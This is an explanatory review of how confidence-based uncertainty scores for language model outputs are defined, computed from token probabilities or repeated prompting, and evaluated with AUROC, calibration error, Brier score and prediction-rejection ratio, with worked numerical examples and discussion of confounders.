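# Confidence-Based Uncertainty Scores for Language Model Outputs: Definitions and Evidence

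## What does a confidence-based uncertainty score measure, and how is it tested?

A confidence-based uncertainty score is a number meant to be high when a large language model's output is likely to be wrong. It is calculated from the model's own signals, such as the probabilities it assigns to the words it generates, the confidence level it generates when prompted, or the agreement among several of its answers to the same question. A confidence score is the same measure with the sign reversed. Language models can generate fluent but false text, and an uncertainty score can warn users of likely errors without a reference source or a human checker. This field of research is called uncertainty quantification.

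### How a model writes, and why probable text can be false

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The result is the next-token distribution. A decoding rule picks one token from it, the program appends that token to the text, and the model computes a fresh distribution given everything so far. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can bring different answers on different runs. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an output gives its sequence probability:

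$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* the output, *T* its number of tokens and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*T*</sub> the tokens in order.

This is the probability of the model writing exactly that string, which differs from the probability that the string is true. Wording alone can change the string's probability. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, yet the model has to divide its probability between them. Training creates a larger gap between the probability of a string and the probability that it is true. In pretraining, the first phase, a model learns to match the distribution of a huge body of text, so a high probability means that words like these tend to come next in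 similar writing.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The paper also proves that errors like this would arise even if the training text contained no errors. The proof turns the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model's probability for it exceeds a certain threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two correction terms that are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model fits its training text well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier does badly on those missing from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model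 should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining.

The judge in this proof is a crude uncertainty score, a cut-off on sequence probability, and the theorem links the model's errors to the cases where that cut-off fails. A falsehood is therefore not guaranteed to have a low probability, and how often it does has to be measured.

### The score as a function

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of uncertainty for language models. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) uses a deliberately broad one, in which an uncertainty score for a fixed model is a function *U*(*x*, *y*) that takes a question *x* and an output *y* and returns a real number. A good function gives lower numbers to reliable outputs, and for factual questions or mathematics "reliable" means correct.

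The definition does not restrict how the function computes the score. It could average token probabilities or count tokens. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a reasoning trace, the intermediate text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, flags errors about as well as the confidence the model states. Few people would call a token count a belief, so when a score works, we can safely conclude only that outputs with high scores are wrong more often. Claiming that the model knows it is unsure requires other evidence, such as a demonstration that the model uses the signal when it decides what to do.

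Researchers also cannot directly check how uncertain a model was, so they test scores against something they can label, nearly always whether the output is correct. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 used correctness, and 81 of those reported only how well the score ranks outputs. The labels come from a grader, either a rule or another model, which marks each output right or wrong and sometimes makes mistakes.

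### Five uses

The oldest use of a confidence score is to decide when to withhold an answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) scores this decision using a threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a mistake loses τ, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The paper tests two methods on trivia questions with the model Qwen3-14B. A filter based on P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, let through 20.2% of the answers, of which 23.0% were wrong. A selector with extra training on labelled answers let through 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. On a second set of questions, the selector again beat the filter, but both scored below zero,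 which is the score for never answering.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way to set the abstention threshold when an operator needs a guarantee on the error rate. The method uses a labelled calibration set to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then selects the largest threshold whose bound is below the target. A system can also defer to a human expert instead of abstaining. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) applies this approach to questions about telecom networks.

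A second use is routing, in which a cheap model answers first and the system passes the question to a more expensive one if the uncertainty score is high. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters handles the questions on which it is most confident, and a 70-billion-parameter model handles the rest. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) cites a comparison of eight scores in which small models matched a large one on the 20% of queries where they were most confident.

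Scores can also be used to choose among several answers to one question. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) score each answer by how far its next-token distributions are from uniform. On mathematics problems with clear final answers, taking the most confident answer did worse than a majority vote over the same samples, so they combined the two methods. They rank *N* answers from most to least confident, and the answer at rank *r* adds (*N* − *r* + 1)<sup>*p*</sup> votes for its final answer. Setting *p* = 0 gives a plain majority vote, and a very large *p* selects the most confident answer.

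Confidence scores can be used to stop generation early and save computation. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a model write 16 complete reasoning traces for a question and use the confidence of those traces to set a threshold. They then stop any further trace when its average confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens drops below the threshold. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, this used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than letting every trace finish. The opposite rule, ending the reasoning once confidence is high, is harder to get right than it sounds because average confidence also rises during incorrect traces, according to *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026).

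Finally, a score can serve as a reward in training. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents Intuitor, a reinforcement learning method that uses the model's own confidence as the only reward, without reference answers.

These jobs require different things from a score, so one test result can't show that it suits all of them. A filter has to rank answers to different questions, and a score that reflects how hard each question is can help with that. Difficulty doesn't help in choosing among ten answers to the same question, because it is the same for all ten. A bet like the one above requires accurate probabilities, not just a ranking. A score used as a reward has to keep tracking correctness as the model is trained to increase it.

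### Ranking: AUROC

The usual test of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is calculated as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect output that are ranked in that order, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

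Take four answers. The two correct ones have scores of 0.1 and 0.6, the two incorrect ones 0.4 and 0.9. That makes four pairs:

- 0.1 against 0.4: right order
- 0.1 against 0.9: right order
- 0.6 against 0.4: wrong order
- 0.6 against 0.9: right order

Three of the four pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all four or multiplying them by a thousand would not change it. This makes it convenient for scores that are not probabilities, which is why Devic and colleagues prefer it. Nobody has to decide whether "very likely" means 0.90 or 0.95.

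A filter needs a threshold, and AUROC does not provide one. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of the errors on one collection of questions, then measured how far the share caught on trivia questions was from that target. For P(True) with the model Llama-3-8B, the average gap was 0.035 when the threshold was also set on trivia questions and 0.255 when it was set on school mathematics. A score that ranks answers well on a test can therefore still fail in use if its threshold was set on a different kind of question.

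### Probabilities: calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers to which a calibrated score gives a 0.7 chance of being correct, 70% are correct. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, sorts outputs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

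$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is a bin and *n* the total number of outputs.

A model can pass this test even if its confidence scores don't help the user tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose it answers 70% of the questions on a test correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the calibration error is zero. But every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Devic and colleagues use this case to argue against relying on calibration error alone.

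The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of being correct and the outcome, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Lower scores are better. Both calibration and discrimination affect the score, and Terven and colleagues note that a better score therefore does not prove better calibration.

Calibration error can improve while the Brier score and the ranking get worse, as the four answers show. If confidence is one minus the uncertainty score, the correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, and the incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.1. The squared gaps between confidence and correctness (1 or 0) are 0.01, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.01, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.185. With two bins split at 0.5, half the answers in each bin are correct, but the average confidence is 0.75 in one bin and 0.25 in the other, so the calibration error is 0.25. If all four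 confidences were 0.5, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the Brier score would worsen to 0.25 and the scores would no longer rank the answers.

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer with some labelled examples can fit a curve that maps raw scores to probabilities. *UCCI* (2026), a study of routing, did this for a score based on token margins and cut the calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03. A curve that always rises cannot fix poor ranking, however, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

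### Filtering: the risk-coverage curve and the prediction-rejection ratio

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots the second against the first as the system lets through more and more answers, starting with the least uncertain. For the same four answers:

| Answers let through | Coverage | Risk with this score | Risk with a perfect ranking |
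|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 100% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The area under the curve sums it up in one number, but that number depends heavily on how often the model is right in the first place. The prediction-rejection ratio, PRR, corrects for this by placing the score on a scale between random rejection and an oracle that throws out every wrong answer first. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, write it in terms of the quality of the retained outputs:

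$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Accuracy averaged over the table's four rows is 0.667 for the score, 0.792 for the oracle and 0.5 for random rejection, which gives a PRR of about 0.57. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than random rejection, and 1 means it does as well as the oracle. PRR also works for tasks such as translation, where outputs vary in quality and aren't simply right or wrong.

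### Confounders

All these measures describe an association between a score and a label. A third factor related to both, called a confounder, can make the score look more or less informative than it is.

An uncertainty score can reach an AUROC that would look respectable in most papers just by detecting which questions are hard. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly and 30 of 100 hard ones, and the score is 0.2 for every easy question and 0.8 for every hard one, whatever the answer. The 120 correct and 80 incorrect answers form 9,600 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The score ranks 6,300 pairs in the right order, those with a correct easy answer and an incorrect hard one. Another 3,000 are ties, and 300 are in the wrong order. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.81. Within either group of questions, however, the score is constant and its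 AUROC is 0.5, so it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones there.

Confounding can also hide a real relationship between a score and errors. If a score tends to rise with output length, and length is unrelated to errors, the rise adds noise that makes the relationship harder to detect.

Matching is the more transparent way to control for a confounder. Evaluators sort the outputs into groups with similar values of the confounder, compute the AUROC within each group, and average the results. In the example above, this lowers the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.5. Each group must be narrow enough that the confounder varies little within it, and must contain both correct and incorrect outputs, because the AUROC is computed by comparing the two. In a small test set, narrower groups are more likely to lack one or the other.

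Regression uses all the data at once, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship between the variables. Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from output length, then keep only the residual, the part of the score that the line does not predict. Suppose the line predicts 0.40 for outputs of 50 tokens and 0.60 for outputs of 100. A 50-token output with a score of 0.45 is then 0.05 above its predicted score, and a 100-token output with a score of 0.55 is 0.05 below. The longer output ranks as more uncertain by raw score but less uncertain by residual. If the true relationship is curved, a straight line leaves some of the confounding in place. Another version of regression predicts errors from both the score and the confounder, then checks whether the score still contributes to the prediction.

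Controlling for length or difficulty can also remove useful information from a score. Longer solutions to school mathematics problems are wrong more often, so for tasks like that Vashurin and colleagues add the genuine length trend back in after subtracting the spurious one. The problem is greater with difficulty. A filter is useful when it withholds answers to hard questions, but a test that holds difficulty fixed doesn't count that benefit. Such a test measures how much the score adds for someone who already knows how hard the question is.

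### Association and cause

Matching and regression adjust only for confounders that researchers have measured well, so neither method establishes causation. Even if a score still predicts errors among outputs of equal length, an unmeasured factor, such as how rare the topic is, may affect both the score and the errors. The result therefore does not show that uncertainty produced the errors or that lowering the score would prevent any.

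*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence causally affects whether it declines to answer. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions while the researchers recorded the confidence in each chosen option. The models then saw the questions again with an added option to abstain. In a regression that also included question difficulty, the earlier confidence was by far the strongest predictor of abstention. Because this was still only an association, the researchers also intervened inside one model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity as it processed questions. The model abstained less when they added the difference and more when they subtracted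 it.

This experiment provides a kind of evidence that no regression could, but its interpretation is still open to dispute. The team defined high confidence as a wide margin between the best answer and the abstain option, so the difference they injected may partly encode a tendency to abstain.

Most of the five uses do not require knowing whether raising confidence improves correctness. A filter, for example, needs only a score that keeps predicting errors under the conditions where it runs. Training on confidence does require this knowledge, because it raises the score in order to improve correctness. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with several rewards that a model generates for itself, including confidence and agreement across samples. Performance first rose and then fell with every reward. Training made the model's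 already likely answers more likely, which helped where its initial confidence agreed with correctness and failed badly where it did not.

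## How are scores computed from token probabilities?

A language model computes a next-token distribution for every token it writes, so a score based on these distributions needs no follow-up question or second answer. Computing such a score means measuring how uncertain the model was at each position, then combining those measurements into one number for the whole output. Kang and colleagues write these two steps as functions *f* and *F*, and almost any *f* can go with almost any *F*. Scores are usually named for both choices, so "mean token entropy" is the average of the entropy at each position.

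### Measuring one position

As an example, a model gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three tokens in its vocabulary. The simplest measurement is the negative log-likelihood of the token that the decoding rule picked, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, this is 0.36 for the first token, 1.61 for the second and 2.30 for the third. A token with a probability of 1 would get 0. Under sampling, the same distribution can therefore produce three different values. The other measurements depend only on the distribution, not on which token is picked.

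Maximum token probability is the probability of the most likely token, here 0.7. The idea comes from classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, credit a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel with using the probability of the selected label as a measure of confidence. Researchers studying generated text often use the logarithm of the maximum token probability, here −0.36. Under greedy decoding, this maximum log probability is the negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed.

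The margin is the difference between the two highest token probabilities. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the margin is 0.5. The margin can distinguish between distributions with the same maximum probability. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a maximum of 0.5, but the margin is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

A related measurement, the logit gap, compares logarithms. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, rank the tokens from most to least probable, starting at 0, and define

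$$\Delta_k = \log p_0 - \log p_k = z_0 - z_k$$

where *z* is the raw number, or logit, that the model computes before the softmax. The softmax divides every token by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction, so the gap can come straight from the logits. In the example, it is 1.25 between the first and second tokens and 1.95 between the first and third. Zhou and colleagues mainly use the gap between the first and twentieth tokens, and found that going further down the list made little difference.

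Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_t(j)\,\log p_t(j)$$

The three terms in the example are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to an entropy of 0.80. Entropy over three tokens ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to log 3, or 1.10, when all are equally likely. The exponential of 0.80 is 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) credits the mean and maximum token entropy scores to a 2020 paper on machine translation by Fomicheva and colleagues.

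### Self-certainty, in two versions

Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty as a measure of how far a distribution is from uniform, the distribution in which all *V* tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\bigl(V\, p_t(j)\bigr)$$

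In the example, the logarithms of 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3 are 0.74, −0.51 and −1.20. The negative of their average is 0.32, which is the score for that position. A uniform distribution scores 0, and higher scores mean more confidence. The score for an output is the average of the scores at all its positions.

Kang and colleagues use KL(*U* ‖ *p*), which gives every token the same weight, 1/*V*, however unlikely it is, whereas entropy weights each token by its own probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. The divergence is not symmetric. The reverse direction, KL(*p* ‖ *U*), equals log *V* minus the entropy, so it would rank positions exactly as entropy does.

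For example, in a four-token vocabulary, the distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.099, 0.001) have the same probabilities for the two most likely tokens and similar entropies (0.87 and 0.81), but their self-certainties are 0.60 and 1.41. The difference comes mainly from the last token, whose probability falls from 5% to 0.1%. In a real vocabulary, nearly all tokens are very unlikely at any given position, so self-certainty mostly reflects how close to zero their probabilities are.

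The paper also tests replacing the uniform distribution with the token frequencies in the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. This made little difference on the same kind of problem but gave worse results on another set, so the paper keeps the uniform distribution.

The second version comes from Fu and colleagues, whose method, DeepConf, uses only the *K* most probable tokens:

$$C_t^{(K)} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_t(j)$$

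With *K* = 3, the example gives (0.36 + 1.61 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.42, which is the original value, 0.32, plus log 3. When *K* covers the whole vocabulary, the two versions differ by exactly log *V*, so they rank any one model's outputs identically. With a smaller *K*, the rankings can differ. The top-2 version gives 0.98 for both four-token distributions above because it leaves out the tokens that differ.

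A high top-*K* score means confidence, even though the formula looks like an average negative log-likelihood. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so when the most likely token's probability rises, the others fall, and their logarithms fall much faster than the most likely token's rises. With *K* = 1, only the most likely token would count, and the most confident distribution would get the lowest score. The top-*K* score equals the average logit gap between the most likely token and each of the top *K* tokens (including its gap of zero with itself), minus the most likely token's log probability. In the example, that is 1.07 + 0.36.

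The table applies the measurements to the example, a uniform distribution and a sharply peaked one.

| Measurement | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | High value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.98 | confidence |
| Margin | 0 | 0.50 | 0.97 | confidence |
| Logit gap, first to second | 0 | 1.25 | 4.58 | confidence |
| Entropy | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 | uncertainty |
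| Self-certainty, original | 0 | 0.32 | 1.98 | confidence |
| Self-certainty, top 3 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 3.08 | confidence |

Maximum probability and the margin cannot exceed 1, while the logit gap and self-certainty have no upper limit. The typical values of these last two scores also depend on the model. Zhou and colleagues set a logit gap threshold for each of five models, and the thresholds ranged from 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B to 19.0 for Qwen3-8B.

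### Combining the positions

The oldest way to combine token probabilities is to multiply them, which gives the sequence probability. One minus this product is the simplest uncertainty score. Each token with a probability below 1 makes the product smaller, which gives long outputs a low sequence probability. An output of 10,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a sequence probability of about 10<sup>−458</sup>. This is too small for a computer's standard number format, so software adds log probabilities instead.

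Dividing that sum by the number of tokens *T* and reversing the sign gives the mean negative log-likelihood, and its exponential is perplexity:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{NLL}}$$

Here *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token at position *t*, and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for all the tokens before it. Perplexity has long been a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair coin toss. Perplexity ranks outputs in the same order as the mean negative log-likelihood, so the two scores always have the same AUROC.

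Some papers average the token probabilities rather than their logarithms. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) includes this mean token probability among its baselines. A single low-probability token lowers this score less than it lowers the exponential of the average log probability. If one token in ten has a probability of 0.001 and the rest have 1, the first score is 0.90 and the second is 0.50.

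An average can hide low-probability tokens. For example, suppose answer A has six tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, and answer B has six tokens with a probability of 0.635 each. The rows below the first combine negative log-likelihoods, so higher values mean more uncertainty.

| Way of combining | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.066 | 0.066 |
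| Mean | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Largest single value | 1.61 | 0.45 |
| Mean of the last two tokens | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Worst window of two tokens | 1.15 | 0.45 |

The product and the mean give the two answers the same score. A scores as riskier than the other answer when judged by its largest value or its worst window, but as safer when judged by its final segment. The right rule depends on whether a brief drop in confidence in the middle of an answer signals an error, which no formula can determine.

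The same choices apply to the other measurements. Averaging entropy over the output gives mean token entropy, and taking the highest value gives maximum token entropy. The maximum can reveal one bad step in a long answer, but it can also come from a harmless position where many continuations would do equally well, such as the first word of a sentence. A longer output has more positions where this can happen.

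Kang and colleagues defend the average by arguing that an early mistake lowers the model's confidence in the steps that follow, so it affects more than one position. They illustrate this with two solutions to a quadratic equation, which is weak evidence for a general rule. One solution has an error in its first step, and its later steps have lower self-certainty than those of the correct solution, even though they contain no new errors.

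### Windows and final segments

Fu and colleagues object that a few very confident tokens can hide long stretches of low confidence. They report that confidence often drops sharply around repeated tokens such as "wait", "however" and "think again". DeepConf therefore averages the top-*K* measurement over a sliding window. The paper calls this average group confidence. For the window *G<sub>t</sub>* that ends at position *t*, it is

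$$C_{G_t} = \frac{1}{|G_t|}\sum_{s \in G_t} C_s^{(K)}$$

The paper turns the windows into a score for the whole trace in two ways, and adds a third score that uses only the end of the trace:

- **Lowest group confidence** is the value of the least confident window.
- **Bottom 10% group confidence** is the average of the least confident tenth of the windows.
- **Tail confidence** is the average over a fixed number of final tokens, 2,048 in the main experiments, the same as the length of a window.

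Neighbouring windows share all but one of their tokens, so the lowest-scoring tenth will tend to come from a few bad passages. The argument for tail confidence is that reasoning often gets worse towards the end of a long trace, where the model also settles on its answer. A program can update lowest group confidence after every token, which lets DeepConf stop a trace early, whereas a full average is not available until the trace is complete.

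The window size has no theoretical basis. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) applies DeepConf with 64-token windows because its problems need shorter reasoning. A 300-token solution fits entirely within a 2,048-token window, so its tail confidence would equal the plain average. Two papers that report "tail confidence" may therefore measure quite different parts of a solution.

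### Which tokens should count?

A score for a reasoning model can cover the trace, the answer or both. Li and colleagues argue that users want to know the probability of the answer given the question alone. In principle, it is a sum over every trace *r* that the model might have written:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(a \mid r, x)\, p(r \mid x)$$

The number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length, so an answer's probability across all traces can't be calculated exactly. The probability of the answer tokens given the one trace the model wrote is easier to calculate, but it is usually too high. Once a trace reaches a total of 64, the model is almost certain to write "64" as its answer, whether or not the working was sound.

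Li and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, using sets in which half the answers were right. Averaged over nine models, the shortcut had a calibration error of 48.4 percentage points, close to the 50 that would result from giving every answer a confidence of 1. The probability of the whole response, including the trace, had an error of 50.0.

Their method approximates the sum. It works backward from the answer through the trace, using the model's attention weights to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to a later one, and keeps at most ten tokens that appear to matter most. It then replaces these one at a time with each alternative the model gave a probability above 1%, and adds up the probabilities of the resulting versions, about seven on average. This reduced the calibration error to 33.6 points, which is still large.

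A score can also cover a single claim within a longer text. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues compute this by multiplying only the probabilities of the claim's own tokens. TokenSAR, one of the scores in their benchmark, weights each token by how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is removed, so a name or a number should count for more than "the".

Even when all tokens have equal weight, a score depends partly on which kinds of token the response contains, because some kinds are easier to predict than others. Zhou and colleagues measured the gap between the most likely and twentieth most likely candidate tokens in 660,480 responses from five models. The gap averaged 14.6 for tokens made of ordinary text and 23.1 for tokens containing digits. In words that the model writes as two tokens, the average gap rose from 15.1 at the first token to 21.4 at the second, probably because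 the start of a word leaves few ways to finish it.

An answer full of numbers can get a higher average score than a prose answer even if it is no more likely to be correct. Giving equal weight to four categories of token (words, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits) usually improved the rankings slightly. Dropping the later pieces of words that were split into several tokens had no consistent effect.

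### What the scores need from a model

The scores require different amounts of access:

| Access | Scores that it allows |
|---|---|
| Probability of each generated token | Sequence probability, mean negative log-likelihood, perplexity |
| Probabilities of the top *K* tokens as well | Maximum probability, margin, logit gap up to rank *K*, top-*K* self-certainty, DeepConf's averages |
| The full next-token distribution | Exact entropy, original self-certainty |

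Anyone who runs an open-weight model has all three. Commercial services often return only the text, as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues point out, and then none of these scores can be computed. Some interfaces return the probabilities of a few leading tokens, which explains much of the appeal of the top-*K* version. DeepConf requests 20 candidates per position. For its early stopping, Fu and colleagues also had to modify the server software that generates the text, which a customer of a closed service cannot do.

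Entropy computed from only the top 20 tokens is an approximation. Zhou and colleagues add up the 20 terms without rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The error is small when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, but it can be large when the remaining probability is spread over many tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.8 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.2 equally, the full entropy is 1.88, but the top-20 version is 0.21.

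### What temperature changes

Temperature is a number *θ* that divides every logit before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*θ* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a model's logits give the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at a temperature of 1, the same logits give (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) at a temperature of 0.5, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35. At a temperature of 2, they give (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), with an entropy of 1.02.

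Temperature affects scores in two ways. It changes which tokens the model is likely to sample, and so changes the text being scored. If the software reports probabilities after applying the temperature, the temperature also changes the score of a fixed text. Fu and colleagues sampled from DeepSeek and Qwen models at a temperature of 0.6 and from GPT-OSS models at 1.0. Raw scores from runs at different temperatures are comparable only if both runs use probabilities from before the temperature was applied.

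The logit gap is the easiest score to correct for temperature. Temperature divides every gap by the same number, so average gaps over the same texts keep their order, which is one reason Zhou and colleagues prefer this score. Temperature can, however, change which of two positions has the higher entropy. In the position above, one token has probability 0.8 and a thousand others share 0.2. At a temperature of 1, its entropy is 1.88, compared with 0.69 for a position where two tokens have 0.5 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the order reverses because the thousand unlikely tokens lose almost all their probability. The first position's entropy drops to about 0.001, while the second's stays at 0.69.

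Many systems sample only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 0.95, and set all other probabilities to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the original self-certainty would be infinite wherever this truncation removed a token. The score therefore has to be computed from the probabilities before truncation.

### Names that clash

"MSP" can stand for two different scores. In research on classifiers, it means maximum softmax probability, the probability of the most likely option in a single distribution. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues use it for maximum sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities over a whole output. The two scores are the same for a one-token answer chosen by greedy decoding, but they can differ greatly for longer answers.

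Even the word "maximum" is misleading in the second case, because the output may not be the most probable one. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, although the most probable sequence starting with B has probability 0.36.

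Li and colleagues use "predictive entropy" to mean the sum of the token entropies, while Braun and colleagues use it to mean their mean. For ten tokens with an entropy of 0.8 each, the sum is 8 and the mean is 0.8. The sum has a basis in information theory because its average over outputs sampled from the model equals the entropy of the distribution over whole outputs. Braun and colleagues take the mean because the sum grows automatically with length. On competition mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.786 for the sum and 0.693 for the mean. They attribute the gap to wrong responses being longer.

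The name "self-certainty" also now refers to more than one score. The original definition covers the whole vocabulary, but Fu and colleagues use the name for the average of their top-*K* measurement, and Zhou and colleagues follow them with *K* = 20. A reported value is therefore hard to interpret without the formula, the value of *K* and the set of tokens it covers.

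## How are scores obtained by questioning the model or sampling several answers?

Other uncertainty scores come from prompting the model again to ask whether an answer is correct, to ask for a confidence level, or to repeat the question and compare the answers. Several of these scores need only the model's text, so they work with commercial services that don't provide token probabilities.

### P(True)

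P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then repeats the question, adds the proposed answer and asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False". This prompt ends with "The proposed answer is:", and P(True) is the probability that the model then gives to option A.

For example, the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to A, 0.2 to B and the rest to other tokens. P(True) is then 0.6, or 0.75 if the program divides by the combined probability of A and B. These two versions can rank answers differently, because the total probability of the other tokens varies from prompt to prompt.

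Like the scores in the previous section, P(True) is based on a next-token distribution. But the probability is not divided between different wordings of the same answer, because a single option stands for "true".

In a variant, the model is first given five of its own sampled answers. For a question about the third US president, the prompt lists James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice) as "brainstormed ideas", and the model then judges whether James Monroe is correct. This improved results for short answers but helped less with long ones, such as computer programs.

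Kadavath and colleagues tested four Anthropic models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, Python programming and filling in missing words. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall. The probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included examples from the same task, marked true or false. Without these examples, nearly all arithmetic answers had a P(True) above 0.5, including the wrong ones. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of answers.

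Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers. One likely reason is that a model has already given a fairly high probability to its own wrong answers.

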